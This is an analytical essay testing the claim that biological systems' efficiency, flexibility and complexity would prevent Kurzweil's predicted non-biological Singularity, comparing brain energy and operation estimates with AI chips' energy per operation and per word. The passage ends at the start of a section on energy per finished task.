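# Are biological systems more efficient, flexible and complex than machines, and would that prevent a mostly non-biological Singularity?

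## What did Kurzweil predict, and what is the objection from biology?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who is now a researcher at Google, has argued since the 1990s that machines will equal human intelligence by 2029 and that people will later merge with them. He expects this to lead to an upheaval in about 2045, which he calls the Singularity. By then, he predicts, most of the intelligence on Earth will be non-biological, meaning it will run on engineered hardware instead of living cells.

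One group of objections to this forecast starts from the strengths of living things, which use very little energy, heal and adapt, and have a more intricate structure than anything engineers have built. Critics infer that machines won't take over most of the world's thinking, or will take much longer to do so than Kurzweil expects. That conclusion doesn't follow directly, because any lead biology has today may not last, and even a lasting lead in some respect may make little difference to where most of the thinking happens.

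### The forecast

Kurzweil has set out the forecast in three books, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and its main dates have barely changed. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would do anything a human can do and would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge exchanging text with it could not tell it from a person. He said that about a thousand people then came to a conference at Stanford and agreed that this would happen, but on average expected it to take a hundred years.

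Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He predicted that supercomputers would have the raw capacity to emulate human intelligence by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020, that good software models of human intelligence would exist by the mid-2020s, and that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. Machines would then repeatedly redesign themselves, too quickly for unaided people to follow. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

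In his third book, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the 2045 date but defined the Singularity as the merger itself, in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. A world in which machines did nearly all the thinking while people stayed as they are could meet the 2005 definition taken on its own, but not the 2024 one, although in 2005 Kurzweil already expected a merger. The 2005 figure, a billion times the intelligence of all humanity, is also far larger than a millionfold gain for each person.

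Fortune gives 2027, not 2029, as Kurzweil's date for computers surpassing human intelligence, but he does not seem to have changed his mind. In September 2026, the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported that he still predicts 2029, and a merger by 2045, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based these dates on a general claim about technology, which he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. In his account, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and talent, which raises the growth rate itself. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually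 reaches its limits, but another replaces it and the growth continues.

Computing is his main example. Its best-known trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil treats it as the fifth paradigm in computing, with integrated circuits following electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 but the larger trend to continue. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that computing speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he explained this acceleration by pointing out that engineers designed the first computers on paper, whereas computers now work out many details of their own successors.

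This is a law only in a loose sense. It combines a historical trend, a plausible account of why the trend has lasted, and a bet that some new paradigm will always arrive in time. We can check the trend against Kurzweil's later figures. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would multiply it roughly 260,000 times over the eighteen years to 2023. In the 2024 book, he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which is a little over thirteen doublings, or one every sixteen months.

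A more concrete prediction also fell short. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that a functional equivalent of the brain needs 10 quadrillion calculations per second, though he noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. The latest figure he gave Science Friday in 2024 was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 135 trillion for $1,000. That is about a seventieth of his own estimate and just enough to meet the lowest ones. He still writes that events have kept to schedule. It might be fairer to say that growth has remained exponential but slower than he predicted, and that at the sixteen-month pace the growth he implied for 2023 will arrive around 2029.

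### Why the machine part would come to dominate

Kurzweil's argument for a mostly non-biological world depends on machine intelligence growing while biological intelligence stays fixed. He wrote in 2005 that machine intelligence at least doubles in power each year, while biological intelligence is "effectively of fixed capacity", since a skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections between brain cells. Machine intelligence must therefore eventually exceed biological intelligence. In the 2005 questions and answers, he expected this to happen as the world reached the 2030s.

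Suppose machines initially supply 1 of 100 units of intelligence and biology supplies the other 99. If the machine part doubles every year and the biological part stays constant, the machine share of the total after *n* years is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99).

| Years elapsed | Machine part | Biological part | Machine share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 99 | 24% |
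| 6 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 99 | 99.4% |

For the first three years very little seems to happen. The machine part passes one half after about 6.6 years, and seven years after that it is nearly everything. Kurzweil often makes a similar point with the Human Genome Project, the effort to read out all of human DNA. He told Fortune that the project was only 1% complete after seven years and that critics called it hopeless, yet seven more doublings were enough to finish it. The comparison makes his argument look slightly stronger than it is, because the genome has a fixed size and seven doublings from 1% complete it. Here the total grows along with the machine part, so seven doublings bring only a narrow majority.

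The starting point has surprisingly little effect on when machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence. If some biological advantage makes each unit of machine intelligence worth a thousand times less than the calculation assumed, machines need about ten more doublings. At one doubling a year, the crossing then comes after 16.6 years instead of 6.6. Kurzweil's later figures imply one doubling every sixteen months, which puts it at about 22 years. A biological advantage of fixed size therefore only delays the crossing, as long as the doubling continues.

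The result depends mostly on that last condition. If the machine part stopped growing after five doublings, its share would stay at 24%. The result would also change if people enlarged the biological part at a similar speed. The calculation assumes that one can add the two kinds of intelligence in a common unit. Kurzweil usually uses calculations per second, which are countable, but a machine that does as many calculations per second as a brain is not automatically as intelligent. He acknowledges this when he treats software as a separate requirement with a later date.

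### What the claims for biology mean

The objection from biology involves the claims that biological systems are more efficient, more flexible and more complex than machines. In ordinary speech, each claim is vague enough that almost any finding could seem to confirm it, so we need to define a few basic terms before we can say what would count as a test.

The brain works through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. In current AI systems, the nearest counterpart of the synapses is the model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers until the system performs well, and inference is running the trained system, for example to answer a question. Brains do not separate the two, because synapses keep changing while the brain is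 working. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, and a watt is a rate of energy use of one joule per second.

Efficiency is the amount of work a system does per unit of energy. Engineers often express it in operations per joule, where an operation is one elementary step of computation, such as a multiplication in a chip. For the brain, most estimates count one signal crossing one synapse as an operation. It is far from obvious that a multiplication and a synaptic signal are equivalent, so a comparison should also measure how much energy a person and a machine each use to do the same task equally well, such as writing a page or solving a problem. Biological systems could be more efficient on one of these measures but not the other.

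Flexibility covers both bodily and mental abilities, and evidence about one is little help in judging the other. Organisms repair damage, rebuild their own parts and reproduce. We can test a machine for these bodily abilities by measuring how much of its own repair and manufacture it does without human help. For mental flexibility, two measures are useful. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Continual learning is the ability to learn new things during use, without a separate training phase or the loss of old skills.

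Complexity is the most ambiguous of the three. It can mean design complexity, which is the length of the shortest description from which a system can be built or grown, or realised complexity, which is the amount of information in the finished system, including everything it has learned. The two can differ enormously for the same brain, because a short description can produce a very elaborate system. An engineer who needs only the description has a much smaller task than one who wants to copy a particular adult brain synapse by synapse. Complexity is also not an advantage in itself, and it bears on the forecast only if intelligence depends on it and engineers can neither reproduce it nor find a simpler route to the same performance.

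Kurzweil has answered only part of this. Chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near*, which replies to critics, has separate headings for the complexity of neural processing and for "holism", but none for energy. In the 2005 questions and answers, he asks himself whether nature is optimal and replies that connections between neurons handle about 200 transactions per second, at least a million times slower than electronics. That may well be true, and it shows that brains are not the best possible computers in every respect, but a slow device can still be very efficient, flexible and complex.

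### What each conclusion would need

Suppose now that some of the claims for biology hold. At least three conclusions might follow, and critics do not always make clear which of them they have in mind:

- Machines can never match living systems.
- Machines can match them, but will not do so by 2045.
- Machines will match them without becoming the larger part of the world's intelligence.

To show that machines will never match biological systems, a critic must identify a barrier that applies to every possible machine, such as a physical limit or a property that living matter has and engineered matter cannot have. Measurements of existing machines cannot establish such a barrier, because they cover only what engineers have built so far. Brains are physical systems, so whatever they do is physically possible, and the critic must also explain why it should be possible only in cells. The biologist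 Michael Denton comes closest to making this case, since he argues that organisms assemble, repair and copy themselves as wholes in a way that no machine does.

The claim about 2045 requires much less, just an estimate of the gap and of how fast machines are closing it. If the gap in efficiency were a thousandfold, to take an illustrative figure, machines would have to double their efficiency roughly every 23 months to close it in the nineteen or so years left. A doubling time of two years would just miss, and one of sixteen months would succeed with years to spare, so a modest disagreement about the rate can change the answer. Several well-known critics question the pace of progress. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", meaning that the brain gets harder to understand as researchers learn more about it. The neuroscientist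 David Linden accepts that people will one day understand the brain, but thinks Kurzweil mistakes rapid growth in data for growth in insight. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), reissued his 2005 review of Kurzweil with a subtitle that likens superhuman AI to fusion power, twenty years away.

The conclusion that machines will make up the larger part of the world's intelligence is different again, because it concerns totals. Machines that equalled people in every skill could remain a small part if electricity, chips or demand ran short. With enough machines, they could become the larger part even if they were worse than brains on every measure in the previous section. Evidence for this conclusion therefore has to come more from costs, supplies and limits to growth than from comparing one brain with one machine. Kurzweil seems to take this view of energy.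 When Science Friday asked him whether AI would exhaust the power grid on the way to the Singularity, he replied that energy from solar and wind was doubling every four years and could meet all of humanity's needs in about ten years. He did not defend the machines' efficiency.

The physicist Theodore Modis, whose data on historical milestones Kurzweil used in 2005, doubts that any such growth continues for long. He thinks real growth processes follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. On his view, a quantity at the point where Kurzweil expects an explosion can grow only about another hundredfold. In the calculation above, if the machine part grew a hundredfold from 1 unit, it would make up almost exactly half of the total.

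## How much does the brain compute on 20 watts?

Arguments for the efficiency of living things usually start with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. In *Brain power*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian (2021) notes that the computer he was typing on needed 80 watts. But to calculate the brain's operations per joule, we also need to know how many operations it performs each second, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

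### Where the energy goes

The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but accounts for 20% of its energy use. Balasubramanian estimates that it uses ten times as much energy per gram as muscle. Almost all of this energy comes from glucose. Cells break down this sugar and use some of its energy to make ATP, a small molecule that powers most of their other activity.

Researchers get different totals partly because they measure at different points along this route. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) gives 17 watts for all the glucose the brain burns, a figure based on brain scans. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts, because it counts only the energy that ends up in ATP. Of that, 4.4 watts go to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Liang (2025), in *AI Compute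 Architecture and Evolution Trends*, calculates 25 watts from a daily consumption of 516 kilocalories. The usual round figure of 20 watts is within a factor of about two of all three totals.

Much of the ATP goes into moving ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A resting neuron keeps sodium ions outside and potassium ions inside, which produces a voltage across its outer membrane. When the neuron fires, channels in the membrane open, ions rush through and the voltage briefly reverses. This spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to the synapses. There it can release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the next neuron and lets more ions through. These flows slightly reduce the differences in ion concentration across the membranes, and molecular pumps use ATP to restore them. The pumps also run while the neuron is silent, because ions leak through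 the membrane. In a 2003 analysis quoted by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie wrote that blocking the main pump cuts energy use by about half.

Ion pumping therefore overlaps with signalling, because it accounts for most of the energy the brain uses to send signals. The 2026 study just mentioned divides the energy by purpose. For a cortex whose neurons fire four times a second on average, it attributes about 44% to synaptic transmission, 16% to spikes, and the other 40% to maintaining the resting voltage and to housekeeping, such as replacing worn-out proteins. Older estimates gave spikes nearly half of the total because they overestimated the energy a mammalian neuron uses per spike. The shares also depend on the firing rate, since a less active cortex uses less energy for signalling but about the same for upkeep.

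This helps to explain why concentrating hard takes so little extra energy. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues reviewed studies that tracked glucose use and blood flow in people who were resting or doing a task. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think* (2025) reports their finding that a brain engaged in an active task uses only 5% more energy than a resting one. For a 20-watt brain, that is 1 watt. If we counted only this extra watt, the brain would look twenty times as efficient. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) argues against doing so, because the brain can't stop its background work, such as regulating the body and processing sights and sounds. That seems right for comparisons with machines, which also use energy on background work that can't be switched off.

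Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divide the budget another way. They define communication as moving a signal from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as transforming inputs into an output. In their model, a neuron computes an estimate or prediction from its inputs and encodes the result in the time between its spikes. Using these definitions, they calculate that computation in the cortex takes about 0.1 watts, while communication takes 3.5 watts.

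The model has some support, because the information a neuron handles per joule peaks at about 2,000 successful inputs, close to the number Levy and Calvert derive from data. The ratio of 35 to 1 still depends on what they count as computation, and Balasubramanian, who discusses their work, wants future researchers to examine such assumptions carefully. Someone who counted delivering a signal to the right few thousand cells as part of the computation would reclassify much of the 3.5 watts assigned to communication. It would also be a mistake to divide the brain's operations by 0.1 watts and compare the result with a chip's operations per watt of total power, since chips use a lot of power for communication too.

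### How the brain keeps the cost down

The brain probably saves the most energy by firing its neurons rarely. Lennie calculated that the human cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a minute left for spikes after its other energy needs are met. If a spike uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, the average neuron can fire about nine times a minute, or once every six or seven seconds. This limit is probably too low, because later work found that spikes use less energy than people had thought. Olin-Ammentorp uses a mean of 0.7 spikes a second, and magnetic resonance measurements suggest about 1.2 in the awake human cortex, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. All these rates are far below the hundreds of spikes a second that some neurons can produce for short periods.

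Neurons are also slow. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, and a faster response would use more energy because the membrane would need more open channels, which would leak more ions for the pumps to return. In *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*, Yanagida, Fujita and Iwaki (2025) describe slowness as a strategy. They tracked myosin, the protein that contracts muscles, as it drifted back and forth at random and gripped its track only after drifting forward. By their calculation, only about one fluctuation in 3,000 is strong enough to be useful, so the protein takes around 300 milliseconds per cycle but turns about 40% of the energy in ATP into work. This is evidence about muscle, and applying it to thought is so far an analogy.

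The brain also saves energy by tolerating noise. Spikes often arrive at a synapse without releasing any neurotransmitter. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* explains rare firing and unreliable release as ways to maximise the information sent per unit of energy, at the expense of the total amount sent. The same research group had tested this idea on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Currents larger or smaller than the natural ones carried less information per unit of energy, although larger currents would have carried more in total. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* reports a similar benefit in an artificial network that learned to recognise objects in images. The experiment on living synapses is the stronger evidence because it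 compared the natural currents with alternatives.

The brain also stores memories where it uses them. The strength of a synapse is part of what the brain has learned, and it acts directly on each signal that arrives. In most computers, memory and arithmetic are in separate places, and numbers must move between them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule). Fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much.

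Signals still have to travel between neurons, but most don't go far. The review *Making BREAD* describes how the brain packs its wiring into three dimensions, with dense local connections and relatively few long ones. Any two neurons are nonetheless only a few connections apart. The long fibres make up about half of the brain but use less energy than the tissue containing the cell bodies, because they have few ion channels.

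None of these savings seems to require living tissue. Olin-Ammentorp recommends that engineers try some of them, particularly placing dense, cheap memory together with computation. Biology may be well ahead in using them today, but that doesn't mean machines can never use them.

### Counting the operations

Most estimates of the brain's computing efficiency amount to some version of one formula:

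operations per joule = (synapses × spikes per second × operations per synaptic event) ÷ watts

Olin-Ammentorp's estimate is the simplest. He assumes the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives a spike 0.7 times a second, which makes 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. He counts each event as one operation and divides by 20 watts to get 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. He concedes that it is "undoubtedly reductive" to treat the timed, random release of chemicals at a synapse as a simple multiplication.

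Kurzweil's numbers are higher. At 20 watts, his 2005 estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations a second comes to 500 trillion per joule. He also describes a hundred trillion connections, each handling about 200 transactions a second, which would make a similar total of 2 × 10¹⁶ a second. But 200 a second is close to what a busy neuron can sustain. At an average neuron's 0.7 spikes a second, the same connections would handle only 7 × 10¹³. The Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen gave a figure comparable to Kurzweil's, crediting the brain with 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second on 10 watts. The science writer Carl Zimmer passed it on in *You're a dim bulb*, describing it as a "meme".

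The most thorough treatment is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how much computing power would let a machine do what the brain does, given the right software. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second comes mainly from modelling the brain's mechanisms. He estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each.

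Carlsmith checked this range with other methods. One scales up the computing power that existing computers need to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina. Another uses the brain's energy budget and the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit must dissipate, to cap the amount of computation. He also considered how much information passes between parts of the brain. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, and that a machine is unlikely to need more than 10²¹.

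Carlsmith asks how many operations a computer would need to match the brain's results, which is slightly different from asking how many operations the brain performs. A brain may do a lot of work that a machine could skip, or do in one step what takes a machine a hundred. His question is more useful for Kurzweil's forecast, because a machine has to match the brain's results, not its internal activity. His range implies that a computer running on the brain's 20 watts would have to perform between 0.5 trillion and 5,000 trillion operations per joule to match it.

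Liang, who works for the chip designer MediaTek, assumes in his 2025 survey that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, a figure he takes from earlier literature. At 25 watts, that is 40,000 trillion operations per joule. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports that 10¹⁸ was also the median of several estimates that AI Impacts had collected. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) derive a higher figure, 6.24 × 10¹⁸, from a model in which neurons form spherical groups.

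| Estimate | What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Power | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olin-Ammentorp | One spike reaching one synapse | 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 20 W | 3.5 to 35 |
| Carlsmith | Arithmetic steps, 1 to 100 per spike crossing a synapse | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 20 W | 0.5 to 5,000 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Calculations in a functional equivalent | 10¹⁶ | 20 W | 500 |
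| Liang | Not specified | 10¹⁸ | 25 W | 40,000 |
| Ma and Guo | Arithmetic steps implied by their own model | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 20 W | 312,000 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Liang's figure is about 11,000 times Olin-Ammentorp's lowest. Power consumption explains almost none of the gap, since 20 and 25 watts are nearly the same, and the number of synapses can explain a factor of ten. With the higher count of 10¹⁵ synapses and a firing rate of 0.7 a second, each synaptic event would have to count as about 1,400 operations to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second. With 10¹⁴ synapses, it would have to count as about 14,000. Even at four spikes a second, the rate assumed in the energy budget above, each event would have to count as at least 250.

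Such a high count is defensible. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second and explains its width by what researchers include. The lowest estimates include only spikes that cross synapses. Higher ones add the way a neuron's branches combine inputs before it fires, and still higher ones add slower chemical signals and the activity of glia, the brain's supporting cells. How much of this complexity matters for intelligence is an open question, and a more detailed simulation does not settle it. Simulating a transistor atom by atom would take an enormous amount of computation, even though the transistor functions as a simple switch.

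Even people who agree to count spikes at synapses can disagree widely on the number. Sharma's lowest figure, 10¹⁵ a second, is higher than Olin-Ammentorp's highest, and Boahen's is ten times Sharma's lowest. Much of the gap comes from different firing rates, which better measurements could settle, unlike the choice of what to count.

AI Impacts has argued for a different unit, traversed edges per second, which measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. It estimated that the brain traverses around 10¹⁴ edges per second, or about 5 trillion per joule. An advantage of this unit is that it measures communication, which Levy and Calvert find uses most of the energy. The AI Impacts figure also fits with Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate, which is not very surprising because both essentially count signals that pass along connections.

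Critics of measuring the brain in computer operations have a point. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* calls assigning nervous systems such a speed "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement". *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives an example of how far off these estimates can be. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had argued that a computer equal to the brain would need 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity uses. At the average energy use per operation of computers at the time, that would imply a brain performing 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, several hundred times Liang's figure. The paper concludes that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

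Ma and Guo conclude that the brain reaches up to 79% of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows. They take this as support for their model, but the operation count behind the 79% comes from that same model. Levy and Calvert define a neuron's computation much more narrowly and estimate that it uses about a hundred million times the physical minimum energy.

### Which claims about efficiency hold up

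The brain's power consumption is well established at roughly 12 to 25 watts, which covers everything the brain does, from controlling breathing to proving theorems. We can therefore compare the energy that a person and a machine use for the same task without deciding what counts as an operation.

Claims about the energy of a synaptic event also hold up reasonably well, because researchers can in principle count these physical events. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, each one uses between about 30 and 300 femtojoules, even if we divide the energy for the brain's entire upkeep among them. This is more than the 20 femtojoules a chip uses to add two numbers, but thousands of times less than the 1.3 nanojoules it uses to fetch them from memory. The brain's advantage here seems to come less from low-energy arithmetic than from not having to fetch data from a separate memory.

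Claims that the brain is a specific number of times more efficient than a computer are much weaker, because the number depends on an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per joule. Liang uses an estimate of 40,000 trillion and finds that the brain was roughly one million to ten million times more efficient than graphics chips in 2012. With Olin-Ammentorp's estimate of 3.5 to 35 trillion, the brain was only about a hundred to ten thousand times more efficient than the same chips.

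The choice of estimate greatly affects when a forecast has chips matching the brain's efficiency. A factor of 11,000 is between thirteen and fourteen doublings. If chips doubled their efficiency every two years, to take a round number, they would catch up about 27 years later under Liang's figure than under Olin-Ammentorp's lowest one, a difference longer than the time left until 2045.

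## Do AI systems use more energy than people for the same work?

Comparing the power used by AI systems and human brains is misleading unless the comparison accounts for how much work each does. A data centre that draws one megawatt uses as much power as 50,000 brains at 20 watts each, which makes AI look extremely wasteful. But the data centre can answer many thousands of people at once, while a brain can hold only one conversation at a time.

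The answer depends on how we measure the work. Brains probably use less energy per operation, but busy AI systems use much less per word. For a finished task, the comparison depends mostly on how long a person would take and how much text the AI has to generate. Training a large model takes far more energy than raising a person, but one trained model can serve millions of people.

### Energy per operation

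Olin-Ammentorp compared the brain with 170 AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most performed fewer operations per joule than even his lowest estimate for the brain, 3.5 trillion. A few approached or passed that estimate, mainly those that store each number in 4 or 8 bits, since multiplying less precise numbers takes less energy.

Sharma finds a much larger gap. He estimates that the brain is still ahead by between 1.5 and 3.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times. (His own inputs give slightly more, 50 to 5,000 times.)

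The two disagree partly because Sharma counts more operations for the brain, which works out at 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule. He also uses a low figure for chips, 1 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip from 2024, has a peak rating of about 4 trillion per joule with 16-bit numbers and 40 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Sharma argues that real workloads achieve far less than the peak because moving data, cooling and idle circuits also use energy. The table shows how much these choices change the comparison.

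| Efficiency of the chip | Brain at 3.5 to 35 trillion per joule (Olin-Ammentorp) | Brain at 50 to 5,000 trillion per joule (Sharma) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion per joule, sustained | Brain ahead 3.5 to 35 times | Brain ahead 50 to 5,000 times |
| 40 trillion per joule, 4-bit peak | Chip ahead 1.1 to 11 times | Brain ahead 1.25 to 125 times |

The sustained figure seems better to use for chips, because the brain's 20 watts also cover all its overheads. If so, the brain is more efficient on either count, but the margin is very uncertain.

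Sharma goes further and writes that a 20-watt cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware on the same kind of pattern recognition. That would follow if machines needed as many operations as a brain for the same task, but they seem to need far fewer, at least for language.

### Energy per word

People in conversation speak at about 200 words a minute. Olin-Ammentorp uses this rate to estimate what a word costs the brain:

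20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

Most people speak at between 100 and 300 words a minute, which works out to 12 joules per word at the slow end and 4 at the fast end. Olin-Ammentorp cites research which finds that people handle information at a similar rate, around ten bits a second, when they play video games or solve a Rubik's cube. This suggests that talking is not an unusually slow way of getting information out of a brain.

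For the machines, Olin-Ammentorp used data on 12 language models from the benchmark in Chung, Liu and colleagues' *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025). They measure the energy the chips draw, because estimates based on a chip's maximum rated power can be up to 4.1 times too high. Once a server is handling as many requests as it can, they divide the energy it uses by the number of tokens it generates. Counting two tokens per word, Olin-Ammentorp found that the models used significantly less energy per word than a human speaker.

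*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on a busy B200 chip. That is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the speaker's 6 joules.

Larger models use more energy, but their energy use grows more slowly than their size. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) finds that the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights uses 7.3 times as much energy per token as the one with 1 billion. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.22 joules per output token for a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 0.37 for a model with 120 billion weights, or about 0.4 and 0.7 joules per word. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much wider range, equivalent to 0.7 to 14 joules per word. At the top of that range, the machine would use more than twice as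 much energy per word as the speaker.

The measurements by Chung and colleagues cover only the AI chips, which account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Including the rest would raise Qwen's figure to between 0.4 and 0.6 joules per word, still at most a tenth of the speaker's. Using speech for the comparison also favours people, because most write much more slowly than they talk. Someone who composes 20 words a minute uses 60 joules of brain energy per word.

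A language model like Qwen 3 32B uses less energy per word than the brain, even though its chips use more energy per operation, because it performs far fewer operations. The model performs about one multiplication per weight for each token, or 64 billion for each word. A speaker takes 0.3 seconds to say a word, and by Olin-Ammentorp's count the brain performs 20 to 200 trillion operations in that time, roughly 300 to 3,000 times as many. The chip performs only about 0.2 trillion multiplications per joule, well below his estimate for the brain.

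Many of the brain's operations have nothing to do with the word, so the comparison doesn't mean that the brain's language areas are inefficient. Energy per word also doesn't measure quality, and a careful sentence from an expert might be worth more than a page of generated text.

### Sharing the cost between users

The low figures for AI depend on batching, in which a chip works on many users' requests at the same time. Batching matters because model weights take up a lot of memory. At two bytes each, the weights of Qwen 3 32B fill 64 gigabytes, far more than fits in the fast memory beside a chip's arithmetic circuits. An Nvidia H100, for example, has a 50-megabyte cache and 80 gigabytes of slower memory.

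To generate one token, the chip loads the weights from the slower memory a piece at a time and multiplies them by the numbers that represent the user's text. It has to load them all again for the next token. If a hundred users are waiting, the chip can apply each piece to all hundred requests before it loads the next one. It does a hundred times as much arithmetic but moves the weights only once, so each user's share of the energy used to move them is a hundredth of what it would be for a single user.

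Olin-Ammentorp describes this with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ (*mb* + *k*) ÷ *b* = *m* + *k*/*b*

Here *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* is the energy needed to move the weights through memory once, and *m* is the additional energy for each request. With a single request, the energy per token is *m* + *k*. As the batch grows, *k*/*b* shrinks towards zero and the energy per token approaches *m*.

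We can estimate both constants from two of the measurements Chung and colleagues made of Qwen 3 32B in conversation. It used 0.209 joules per token with 128 requests in the batch and 0.151 joules with 512. Solving the two equations gives about 9.9 joules for *k* and 0.13 joules for *m*.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word | Compared with a speaker's 6 joules |
|---|---|---|---|
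| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 3.3 times as much |
| 2 | 5.1 | 10 | 1.7 times as much |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.2 | Slightly less |
| 8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | Less than half |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.9 | About a seventh |
| 128 (measured) | 0.209 | 0.42 | About a fourteenth |
| 512 (measured) | 0.151 | 0.30 | A twentieth |

The first five rows are only rough, because they extend a simple formula well beyond the two measurements. But a separate calculation gives a similar answer for a single user. According to Sharma, the B200 moves about 8 terabytes a second and draws about a kilowatt, so reading 64 gigabytes of weights would take 8 milliseconds and use about 8 joules.

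With a chip dedicated to one user, this model would therefore use around three times as much energy per word as a human speaker. With four simultaneous users, the chip would use less energy per word than the speaker. If we count the whole data centre, that would take six to eight users.

The drawback of larger batches is that each user waits longer between tokens. The brain avoids this trade-off by keeping its memories in the synapses that use them. It also stores much more than an AI accelerator. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in his survey has 288 gigabytes of memory.

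A lone user can also save energy by using a smaller model. If *k* is proportional to the number of weights, a model with 4 billion weights would need about 2.5 joules per word without batching. However, when Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested small models with one request at a time, as on a laptop, the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen 3 gave acceptable answers to only about half of the queries. Data-centre chips also delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as personal-computer chips running the same models.

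The dependence on batching may explain why some researchers still regard energy as a basic weakness of AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) report the conclusions of a workshop of about seventy neuroscientists, engineers and officials. They list inefficiency in energy and data among three fundamental gaps in current AI, and argue that it limits who can build these systems and where they can run. A household robot, for instance, can't share a processor with hundreds of other robots unless its computation runs in a data centre. Their claim can therefore be true even if a chatbot in a busy data centre uses less energy per word than a person.

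### Energy per finished task

People usually want an answer, a report or a working program, not a certain number of words. Machines and people may write very different amounts of text to produce the same result.

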